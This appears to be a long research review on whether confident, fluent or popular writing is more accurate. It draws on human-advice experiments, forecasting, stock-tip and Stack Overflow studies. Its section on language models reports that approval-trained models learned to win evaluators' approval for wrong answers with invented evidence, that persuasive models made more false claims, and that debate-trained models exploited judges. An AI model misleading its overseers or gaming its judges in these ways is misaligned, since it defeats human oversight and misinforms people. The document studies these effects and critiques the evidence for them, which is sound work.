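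This group made its estimates after writing, so either the prospect of persuading people or the act of arguing could have raised its confidence. Soldà and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele that separates the two. Its participants estimated their performance before a face-to-face interview, and those who knew they would have to persuade the interviewer were more overconfident. Schwardmann and van der Weele also raised or lowered people's confidence with partly random feedback, and found that higher confidence made them more persuasive.

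People may be especially willing to flatter themselves about their test scores, so the effect could be weaker for claims about AI policy. But authors can choose what to look up much more freely than participants who could check ten answers. Someone planning a post in favour of the testing law might read about the rules that worked and never read about the ones that failed. They would be sincerely confident in the finished post, so a reader who looked for signs of bluffing would find none.

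### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

If confident writers gain more influence, authors who give honest probabilities might lose readers to those who don't. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested this in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Most of the studies asked people to predict the results of sports games. Gaertig and Simmons separated whether the adviser sounds unsure from whether the advice allows for more than one outcome, two things that earlier researchers had often combined.

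Participants rated advice about a baseball game according to its wording. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) give these results:

| Wording | Rating compared with a flat prediction that the Cubs will win |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but" the Cubs will win | Lower |
| "I am very confident that" the Cubs will win | Higher |
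| There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win | Higher |
| I am 57% confident that the Cubs will win | About the same |
| The Cubs are more likely to win | No lower |
| The Cubs will probably win | Lower |

More than four in five participants chose an adviser who gave approximate chances over one who made flat predictions. The result surprised the blogger, who makes population projections for local councils and had assumed that clients want a single number. The blogger also wondered whether anyone prefers a 95% prediction to a certain one, unless certainty makes the adviser less credible. It may do so in sport, where people are used to seeing favourites lose.

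Because people may not follow the advisers they rate highly, the same two researchers later measured whether people follow uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice …?*, ran 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 participants. Everyone made a forecast and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or another person. Some participants saw only a number, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the adviser's, and earned money if it was close to the actual result.

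The range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's forecast. The effect was in this direction in 11 of the 12 studies, though it was often too small to be statistically significant in a single study. It didn't depend on how wide the range was or how good the advice was. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people whose own guess fell outside the range may have realised their guess was unreasonable.

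These results can be reconciled with Price and Stone's, because people could easily prefer 80% to 65%, as the students did, and also prefer a probability to a flat prediction, as the sports fans did. People in the 2018 studies also preferred probabilities such as 73% or 85% to ones near 50%, perhaps because they found them more informative, according to INSEAD Knowledge. An author therefore loses little by giving a probability but may gain by exaggerating it. That is a problem for honest authors on questions such as whether a delay would do more good than harm, where the best estimate may well be 55%.

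Forum authors often express doubt in the way participants liked least, by giving a post an epistemic status that calls it speculative or uncommitted. This resembles "I am not sure, but". Attaching a probability to each main claim is closer to the advice that participants liked, and is also more useful because it shows readers which claims the author doubts.

### Readers who distrust certainty

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, and regular readers of AI strategy may react differently. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who scored poorly took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those who scored well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident forecasters were more expert. This reversal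 disappeared when people had reason to think the outcome was nearly certain.

Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seem more expert when their confidence varies between predictions. A forecaster could even seem more expert after becoming less confident on average, if their confidence also varied more. Readers can sensibly look for such variation, since someone who knows a subject should find some questions easier than others.

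LessWrong's readers may well resemble the people who did well on the puzzles. If so, they would penalize a hesitant author less than the older experiments imply. But authors can fake careful-sounding doubt as easily as certainty. An author who has learned what these readers like can add probabilities such as 60% and 85% to a post without any basis, and readers could detect this only from the author's track record.

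What readers count as expertise can also change. In an experiment described in Scientific American, 240 managers with hiring experience watched short videos before assessing a job candidate who seemed either very confident or humble about their limitations. Depending on the video, managers became more or less likely to see a candidate as an expert. The researchers do not yet know whether these changes can last for weeks or months. Readers of a forum that encourages people to state probabilities get a similar lesson over a much longer period.

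### Long arguments, familiar authors and readers who reply

The advice in most of these experiments was a sentence or less. The essays in Soldà and colleagues' experiment were longer, but they were about quiz scores. Someone posting about the testing law may be sure that it will pass, fairly sure that it will delay some models, and doubtful about its benefits. Readers might remember each level of confidence, or they might remember only that the writer seemed to know the subject. In the second case, the writer's justified confidence about the politics could make a weak argument about the benefits more persuasive.

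Forum readers also encounter the same authors repeatedly, so an author who expects to need readers' trust later has a reason not to risk it on a doubtful claim. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, studied this with a joint investment in which a leader knew more than the followers about the likely return and often had more to gain from investing. Leaders protected their credibility by not recommending some investments that might have earned them money. Authors have less reason to hold back when readers will never find out whether the advice was good.

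On a forum, a specialist can also ask an author to justify a confident claim. Pulford and colleagues' students similarly asked their partners how sure they were, but the fictional advisers in the other experiments never had to answer questions. A good objection in the comments could expose overconfidence long before the outcome is known, though such exchanges could also favour authors who are quick and assured in debate.

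*When advisors do not know what is best for advisees* is subtitled *Uncertainty inhibits advice giving*, and uncertainty may also discourage commenters from posting objections. A specialist who is 60% sure of having found a mistake in a confident post might say nothing, and other readers would then take the lack of objections as a sign that the post is sound.

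## Studies of text written by language models

Developers of language models collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to produce answers that people would rate higher. Forum authors may gradually learn to write more like the posts that win votes, but nobody can observe that learning closely. With a model, researchers can ask questions with known answers before and after training and see whether it became more accurate or only better liked. Language models also let anyone produce fluent prose with little effort, so researchers can test whether good prose still goes with good work.

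### Training on approval

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters tend to trust a confident tone, the reward model will probably give higher scores to answers with that tone, and the finished model will probably write in it more often.

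Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that raters trust a confident tone. They instructed several models to answer either assertively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers who had not seen these instructions to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed more of the errors in assertive answers. In cautious answers, they reported more errors than in answers written without instructions about tone, while the researchers found fewer. A separate group's ratings of overall quality rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

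In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how training on approval affects language models. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story available, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one built for this task and the other from general ratings of chatbots.

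| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so they weren't just being careless. The trained models' arguments had fewer contradictions and contained more believable invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests evaluators wrote.

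Many people have cited this experiment as proof that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but it had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the software cut the stories off so early that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues reran the training for the general reward model with a newer language model, full stories and a few other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming task, where the software had also cut off roughly a third of the problems.

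Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They said that cutting off long texts is common, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. One reader objected that the original paper had presented the setup as standard practice.

The critics are right that the result is weak evidence about well-run training. It may be more relevant to AI strategy, because neither authors nor voters in that field can look up the answer to a question such as how long the testing law would delay a model. Voters can reward only how good the argument seems to them. The rerun suggests that pursuing approval can make answers more accurate when both sides can see the evidence.

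### Persuasion and accuracy

Larger experiments since then have measured whether text becomes less accurate as it becomes more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on political issues. Participants rated how much they agreed with an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation that lasted about nine minutes on average. Another model, using web search, rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

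The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. It also made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. The researchers also had some models write at least a dozen candidate replies, and used a reward model to pick the one most likely to change the participant's mind. Among the open models they had trained, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

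In the most persuasive setups, a conversation contained 22.1 checkable claims on average, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all setups. Participants in the most persuasive setups therefore read roughly seven false claims per conversation instead of one, but also about 16 true ones instead of five.

The false claims don't seem to have changed people's minds. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A model that produces many claims quickly may just make more mistakes. More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among models that the researchers had trained in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

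Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with people, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Coaching narrowed the gap slightly. The gap closed when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

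Tone explains little of the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for both did not shrink its lead. The number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did best. Readers may therefore be swayed more by how many specific factual claims a post contains, accurate or not, than by how sure it sounds.

The evidence that accuracy doesn't matter is weaker than the evidence that the number of claims does. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. But 13 groups is a small sample, and a persuader who makes more claims usually makes more accurate ones too. More worryingly, whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation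 of 0.05). Participants may have noticed some mistakes without suspecting a lie, so the correlation probably understates how much they noticed.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the effect of persuasive posts on AI strategy fades in the same way, it should influence LessWrong's annual review less than votes cast on the first day, although reviewers who reread a post may be persuaded again.

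People can learn to discount a bad source if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with a model that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Sah and colleagues found the same pattern with human advisers.

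Fay and colleagues had found that truthful messages were more persuasive than false ones, but Jones and colleagues found this advantage only when participants were already very confident of their answer. Flattery was the tactic most often associated with success. In a much smaller study, *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), nine students who received wrong feedback on a physics problem rated its correctness 4.0 on average, while 27 who received correct feedback rated it 4.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

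### What an opponent adds

The persuader had no opponent in any of these experiments. AI safety researchers also study debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. They hope debate will let people supervise AI systems that know more than those people do.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of questions about stories as Wen and colleagues, but its judges could not read the stories. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

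| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two possible answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposing debaters | 88% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This process did not reward correct answers. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the lone advisers did.

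The results can go in opposite directions because only a debate gives the judge both sides. If a lone adviser defends the wrong answer half the time and always persuades the judge, the judge is right half the time, which is no better than chance. In a debate, both sides are equally skilled, so their rhetoric largely cancels out. But the debater with the correct answer has better material, because passages in the story support it and the opponent's account contains mistakes to point out. Greater skill helps that debater find and use both.

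This advantage depends on evidence the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell. A post about the testing law can link to the text of the bill and to companies' public statements, which work like verified quotations. But no document records how long the delay would be, so two skilled debaters might leave readers as uncertain as before.

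Newer experiments have found smaller or less consistent benefits. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave neither side a secret text. People judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone adviser made no reliable difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). There were two possible answers, so people who had read a debate did only a little better than chance.

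Debate helped AI judges less consistently. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also describe earlier work by Kenton and others in which, when the debaters had no private source, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly. Wells and others (2026) found that training models to win debates made them better at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

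Debate has also been useful on COVID-19, a subject where people hold strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% accuracy on disputed claims after a debate, and AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

The two sides of a debate may not need to compete. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models work together to find exactly where they disagreed and examine the evidence on that point. Less expert AI judges were then right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. An opponent may therefore help mainly by looking for the weak step in an argument, which a cooperative critic can also do.

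On a forum, a commenter can be this critic. But the author may have several thousand words at the top of the page while the critic has a few paragraphs near the bottom, and many readers vote before any critic comments. Reading a new post is therefore more like hearing from a lone adviser than watching a debate. Khan and colleagues assigned half of their advisers a wrong answer to defend. Nobody does this to forum authors, so if most of them are right, their posts should do less harm than those advisers did.

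### Fluent prose without the work

Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Participants in their user study still preferred ChatGPT's answers to the human ones 35% of the time, because they were comprehensive and well phrased, and overlooked the wrong information 39% of the time. They therefore noticed it more often than not, despite the good phrasing and with no opponent to point it out. The error rate is for a 2023 model, and today's models are far better at programming, but readers who rarely meet an error may also stop looking for one.

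Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether writing style still indicates the quality of research. They collected about 2.1 million preprints (papers that researchers post online before a journal has accepted them) from January 2018 to June 2024. To identify papers written with a model's help, they compared the words in each abstract with those typical of human and model-written abstracts. They measured the complexity of the writing with a standard formula based on sentence length and syllables per word, and treated a paper as better if a journal or conference had published it by June 2024.

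Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers that showed no sign of a language model's help, but with a lower chance among papers that did. They found the same reversal when they used referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference, and when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

This goes further than the worked example of easy polish, in which polish became a very weak sign of soundness but never a sign of unsoundness. A reversal could occur if researchers with weak results rely on models most heavily, or if careful researchers simplify a model's wording and careless ones leave it as it is. In both cases a reader would learn something from heavy, ornate prose, but only after working out that a model had probably written it.

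Kusumegi and colleagues' result concerns complex language, which is a traditional sign of expertise but not the same as good prose. The result might differ for clear, simple writing. Complex language was associated with success among the human-written preprints, whereas Oppenheimer's readers thought less of authors who used needlessly long words. Complex language in a real paper may partly reflect a difficult subject, while Oppenheimer substituted the longest synonyms he could find without changing the subject.

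Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality. Some referees may recognise a model's style and mark the paper down for it, which would produce part of the reversal even if the research were no worse. Papers from 2023 and 2024 had at most 18 months to get published before the researchers stopped counting. The detection method used only abstracts and probably missed papers whose authors edited the text heavily, so the papers it caught may be the less careful ones. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show cause and effect, and that newer models could change the pattern.

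Researchers who started using language models posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive, than similar researchers who did not. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names, many of whom were probably writing in a second language. For them, a model may remove clumsy wording that would have led readers to underrate good work.

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), a later analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that help from a model is "not simply a marker of lower-quality or less serious scholarship". This is compatible with the earlier finding, because papers written with models could be about as good as others on average while the most ornate ones are worse.

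### Forum rules on posts written with models

LessWrong does not allow first-time writers to include any text from a language model in their submissions. Established users may use a model as a writing or research assistant, but the site says that a model's essay pasted in with little or no editing will usually fall below its standards. Since a 2026 policy update, authors have had to put text that a model wrote inside a marked block. The same rules presumably apply to Alignment Forum posts, which also appear on LessWrong.

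In the comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, one author complained that the label for model-written text covers very different amounts of human work and looks like advice to ignore the text. By the author's reading, the rule would apply to several of their own popular posts, including one on the direction of research into how AI models work. They had written these posts with substantial help from a model and then edited them, some lightly and others heavily. LessWrong's readers have evidently upvoted such writing when an expert supplied the ideas. Another commenter had seen posts of plainly careless model output reach about 20 karma.

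The EA Forum first asked authors to disclose their use of models. Under the revised rules of July 3, 2026 (Tremlett and Francis, 2026, *EA Forum LLM-use policy*), software scans every new post and labels it with the amount of AI writing it contains, but comments get no label. The staff are also moving more low-quality or off-topic writing off the front page, and they consider text written entirely by AI overwhelmingly likely to be one or the other.

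Nobody appears to have published data comparing votes for posts written with models and votes for other posts. The EA Forum's labels make a comparison possible, but a label may itself discourage upvotes, and a post that staff remove from the front page will get fewer votes whatever its quality. Running the same software on posts from before the policy began in May 2026 would be more informative, because voters saw no labels on them. That would show whether readers had upvoted model-written prose as readily as human prose, though someone would still have to check the posts' claims to find out whether accurate posts had received more votes.

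## Popularity and accuracy in fields where answers can be scored

Many claims about AI strategy may never be settled, but claims in some other fields, such as predictions about baseball games, share prices and whether experiments will replicate, can be checked against results. Several teams have used such fields to test whether the most popular people or pieces of writing are also the most accurate. Mostly they aren't, although in some cases popularity is unrelated to accuracy rather than a sign of inaccuracy.

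### Famous political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts to put probabilities on future events, such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. The project ran for almost 20 years because Tetlock had to wait for the outcomes (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock report that about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions. Begley's *Why pundits get things wrong* gives 82,361 predictions by 284 pundits, probably because it counts the probability of each possible outcome as a separate prediction.

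The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Qualifications and access to classified information made no significant difference, but style of thinking did. Tetlock called experts who explained most things with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them foxes. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists their accuracy on a scale where higher is better and the average expert scores zero. Foxes scored 0.015, random guessing −0.01 and hedgehogs −0.025. Hedgehogs did worse within their own specialties than outside them.

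Hedgehogs were also better known. *Expert political judgment* (Tetlock, 2006) reports that experts who tended to frame arguments as "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). The second correlation is modest. If both traits followed a bell curve, about 59% of the more balanced half of the experts would also be in the less prominent half, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated.

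Experts' fame had only a mild negative correlation with their accuracy, according to Overcoming Bias. It was the strongest predictor among background factors such as education and experience, but thinking style was a stronger predictor than any of them. Begley therefore overstates the link when she calls fame the best predictor of a pundit's accuracy, "in a backward sort of way". Readers should have trusted a famous expert's forecasts a little less than average, but given more weight to how the expert argued if they had seen it.

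Tetlock thinks fame and overconfidence each cause the other. Overconfident experts give journalists better quotations, and they may also try harder to get quoted. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*), he advises experts who want media attention not to be diffident. Fame may also make experts worse by taking up the time they once spent on research.

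Optimists and pessimists both exaggerated. Tetlock's *The problem with punditry* reports that, in ten-year forecasts, "boomsters" gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that occurred 15% of the time, while "doomsters" gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that occurred 12% of the time. Readers could not have avoided overconfident forecasters by choosing the gloomier ones.

The study has a weakness for this comparison. Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity to get them to take part, so nobody could publicly win or lose. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes that he did not design the study to bring out the experts' best performance. He scored them on what they told him in private, not on the public statements that had made them famous. Some of the famous experts may have put less effort into a questionnaire that could not help their careers.

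### Baseball predictions on Twitter

Editors and producers choose which experts appear on television, so Tetlock's results might reflect their taste rather than the public's. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, avoided this problem by using Twitter, where people decide for themselves whom to follow. They collected more than a billion tweets that mentioned a team or its city, starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, and used software to pick out 1.6 million predictions. The software classed predictions with strong verbs as confident, so "the Bears will destroy the Dogs" counted but "the Bears will beat the Dogs" did not.

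Smith and Wooten then estimated how an account's follower count varied with its confidence and accuracy, adjusting for the account's age, number of tweets and engagement with other users. They classed people who claimed sports expertise as professionals if their accounts were verified and as amateurs if not.

| | Extra followers for constant confidence | Extra followers for perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|
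| Professionals | Almost 17% | 3.5% |
| Amateurs | Almost 20% | 7% |

A realistic improvement in accuracy would bring even fewer followers than the table suggests, because hardly anyone can call every playoff game correctly, whereas anyone can use a strong verb every time. Amateurs gained as much from confidence as professionals did, so Smith and Wooten conclude that the public wants confident pundits and the networks merely supply them.

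Followers may have been right to ignore accuracy in this case. If nobody can predict baseball, it makes sense to follow whoever is the most fun to read. Science 2.0 reports that the professionals were right 47% of the time and the amateurs 45%, both worse than a coin toss. The well-known accounts listed by Smith and Wooten each made between 9 and 39 predictions. Over 30 evenly matched games, someone with no skill will often score between 40% and 60%, so a good playoff record is mostly luck and a poor guide to next year.

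The study also compares accounts at one moment, so it cannot show that confident language attracted the followers. People with large audiences may feel freer to use strong verbs. Most followers had presumably chosen these accounts for reasons unrelated to a few weeks of predictions.

### Investment tips

In *Finfluencers*, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) analysed 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people on StockTwits, a site where investors share stock tips. The posts date from July 2013 to January 2017, according to slides the researchers presented in 2025. For each post that was clearly positive or negative about a share, they calculated how much someone would have gained or lost by acting on it, usually over the next 20 trading days, after adjusting for overall market movement.

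A poster can do well for a while by luck, so Kakhbod and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats each poster's results as a mixture of skill and chance, and used it to estimate how many posters were skilled. They estimate that 28% had real skill, with returns of up to 2.6% a month above what the market would explain, and 17% had none. The other 55% were "antiskilled", meaning their advice was reliably bad and following it would have lost 2.3% a month.

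The skilled posters had fewer followers than the others. Kakhbod and colleagues used follower counts from February 2018, a year after the last post in the sample, so followers had had time to see how the tips turned out but had not moved to the better posters. Swiss Finance Institute's *Finfluencers under the Microscope* summarises the explanation, which is that posters attracted followers by posting often and entertainingly, even when their posts were too optimistic and came near a price peak. Antiskilled posters tended to recommend shares that had just gone up, while skilled ones more often went against recent returns and the mood of the site.

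Kakhbod and colleagues think followers could have used these habits to pick out the skilled posters. Even together, though, the habits are too weak a sign to do this reliably. Someone who posted ten times as much as another poster was an estimated 3.3 percentage points less likely to be skilled, and someone whose opinions were all positive was about 3 points less likely to be skilled than someone whose opinions were half positive.

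Past results would not have settled which posters were skilled either. For the typical poster, the margin of error on the measured monthly return was several times larger than the return itself, and fewer than 3% of posters were unambiguously skilled. Each tip's outcome was known within a month, but it took a great many tips to distinguish a good adviser from a lucky one, and most followers probably never tried to do so.

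Sites that choose their writers seem to do better. Kakhbod and colleagues cite estimates that 56% of authors on Seeking Alpha, which has editorial standards, can predict the direction of share prices, and that about 94% of professional analysts can. They also cite one study in which StockTwits users outperformed Seeking Alpha authors, so the advantage isn't certain. If it is real, it supports choosing posts or authors by hand, as the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum's featured page do. However, editors of investment articles have the advantage of eventually learning from share prices which authors were worth publishing.

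### Code that works and is not safe

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, has a voting system much like the forums'. Readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Authors earn reputation from upvotes, which gives them privileges such as editing other people's posts but doesn't make their votes count for more.

Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, used this record to test whether votes identify secure code. They selected answers about Java security whose code also appeared in other answers, and checked the code by hand against a list of known weaknesses. They found 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

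The insecure answers had an average score of 14 and the secure ones an average of 5, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.97). Fischer and colleagues used a test that compares how answers rank, and a typical insecure answer ranked about as high as a typical secure one. A few very popular insecure answers probably pulled up the insecure average. A high score was therefore not a reliable sign that an answer was either secure or insecure.

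Acceptance did not help identify secure answers either. Of the 536 accepted answers, 239 (45%) were insecure, the same share as among all the answers. Repetition was a slightly misleading sign of security, because insecure code appeared in 3.8 near-copies on average and secure code in 3.0.

Fischer and colleagues say readers cannot rely on an author's reputation either, but their own counts slightly favor users with high reputations. Users with at least 20,000 points of reputation wrote 208 of the answers, and 34% of those were insecure, compared with 47% of everybody else's. (Elsewhere they give a smaller count, 26 insecure answers out of 72, or 36%.) A reader who trusted these users would still have gone wrong about a third of the time, but less often than a reader who followed the votes.

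When a program connects to a website, it should check the site's certificate, a kind of digital identity document. If the check fails, the programmer sees an error. The quickest fix is a few lines of code that accept every certificate, which removes both the error and the protection. Fischer and colleagues found 32 near-copies of such code. The people who asked had accepted 13 of these answers, one answer warned against using the code in a real product, and six had a comment about the danger. These answers help explain the votes, because voters could run the code and see that it worked, but doing so would not show them an attack that had not happened yet.

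People recommended certain methods before security researchers showed that they were unsafe, so some voters could not have known better. Older answers had also had longer to collect votes. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) found it doubtful that warnings affected scores much, and noted that a person who writes a warning can vote the answer down only once.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues, in *Are code examples on an online Q&A forum reliable?*, automatically checked 217,818 Stack Overflow posts and found that 31% might misuse the software they relied on, in ways that could crash a program or waste its memory. These faults, too, may not show up when someone first tries the code. Accepted and upvoted answers were not necessarily more reliable than others.

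*Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) reran an earlier study on newer data and found that the share of accepted answers with insecure code had fallen from 9.8% to 2.2%. These percentages are far lower than 45% because they come from a much broader set of answers. The rerun again found no relation between an author's reputation and the chance of posting insecure code. *Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025) found that people with more expertise in a skill get more votes for answers that require that skill. But 10% more expertise brought only 0.14% more votes, so an author with twice the expertise might expect only about 1% more.

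Early signals of approval also affect later votes. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) describes a study by Gantayat and others (2015), which found that once the asker had accepted an answer, voters favoured it over rivals whose scores had been similar or higher before. A curated post on LessWrong may benefit in the same way.

The qualities that voters do reward are hard to identify. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, including votes on answers about programming and mathematics. They compared a model that could learn from the whole text with models that could use only criteria people can put into words or a program can check. The full model predicted people's choices better in every field, even mathematics, and stated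 criteria explained community votes less well than the choices of editors and judges. These criteria left more of people's preferences unexplained when the work was new, surprising and clearly written. The study did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the extra appeal of such work could come from either charm or insight that voters recognise but cannot define.

### Findings that failed to replicate

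Researchers endorse one another's work by citing it, and other teams sometimes test that work by repeating the experiment. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) compared citations with replication results for 80 studies. Papers whose findings failed to replicate received an average of 16 more citations a year than those whose findings held up, according to Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate 'get more citations'*. Among papers in Nature and Science, the gap was 38 to 44 citations a year, but that sample included only eight failures and 13 successes, so one or two famous papers could account for much of the gap.

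Some of the extra citations to papers that failed to replicate might have come from critics, but UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* reports that people tend to keep citing these papers as though they were true long after the failure is public. A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original finding was false, since the second team may have been unlucky or done something differently. Such cases would make the comparison less clear, but they wouldn't explain why the papers that failed were cited more.

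Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that journal reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. If so, journals will publish many surprising findings that are wrong, and these will attract attention because they are surprising. This selection effect would make interesting papers less reliable, just as it could make the clumsy posts on a front page the soundest.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy write that "experts can predict well which papers will be replicated", so the people who read and cite these papers can often tell which findings are doubtful if somebody asks them. A citation shows that a paper was relevant, well known or helpful for introducing a topic, not whether the person citing it expects it to replicate. Karma has the same limitation, so low accuracy among popular posts would not prove that forum readers have poor judgment. Asking them how likely a claim is to be true might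 reveal knowledge that doesn't show in their votes.

### What accurate forecasters write

If popularity is a poor guide, readers could look for signs of accuracy in the text itself. Gardner and Tetlock say that Tetlock's hedgehogs were more likely to call things certain or impossible, and to write "moreover" as they added reasons for one conclusion. His foxes wrote "however", "although" and "but" more often, because they kept considering the other side.

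Later researchers have used software to look for such patterns in the reasons people write beside their forecasts. Karvetski and others (2022) compared forecasters of very different ability across several tournaments. The best forecasters were more likely to weigh conflicting considerations and to compare an event with similar past cases. Zong and others (2020) found that a model could predict a forecaster's skill from language alone, both on geopolitical questions and in analysts' forecasts of company earnings.

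A post about the testing law might include a comparison with how long companies took to adapt to similar laws. A reader can look for such a comparison on the day of publication without knowing anything about AI companies. It is a better sign of correct analysis than an elegant sentence because finding a sensible comparison takes some work, though a writer can now get plausible ones from a language model without thinking about them.

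Too much qualification can reduce accuracy. When Tetlock had experts work through a range of alternative scenarios before forecasting, the foxes became less accurate, apparently because they gave too much weight to unlikely possibilities. The hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios, and their accuracy didn't fall.

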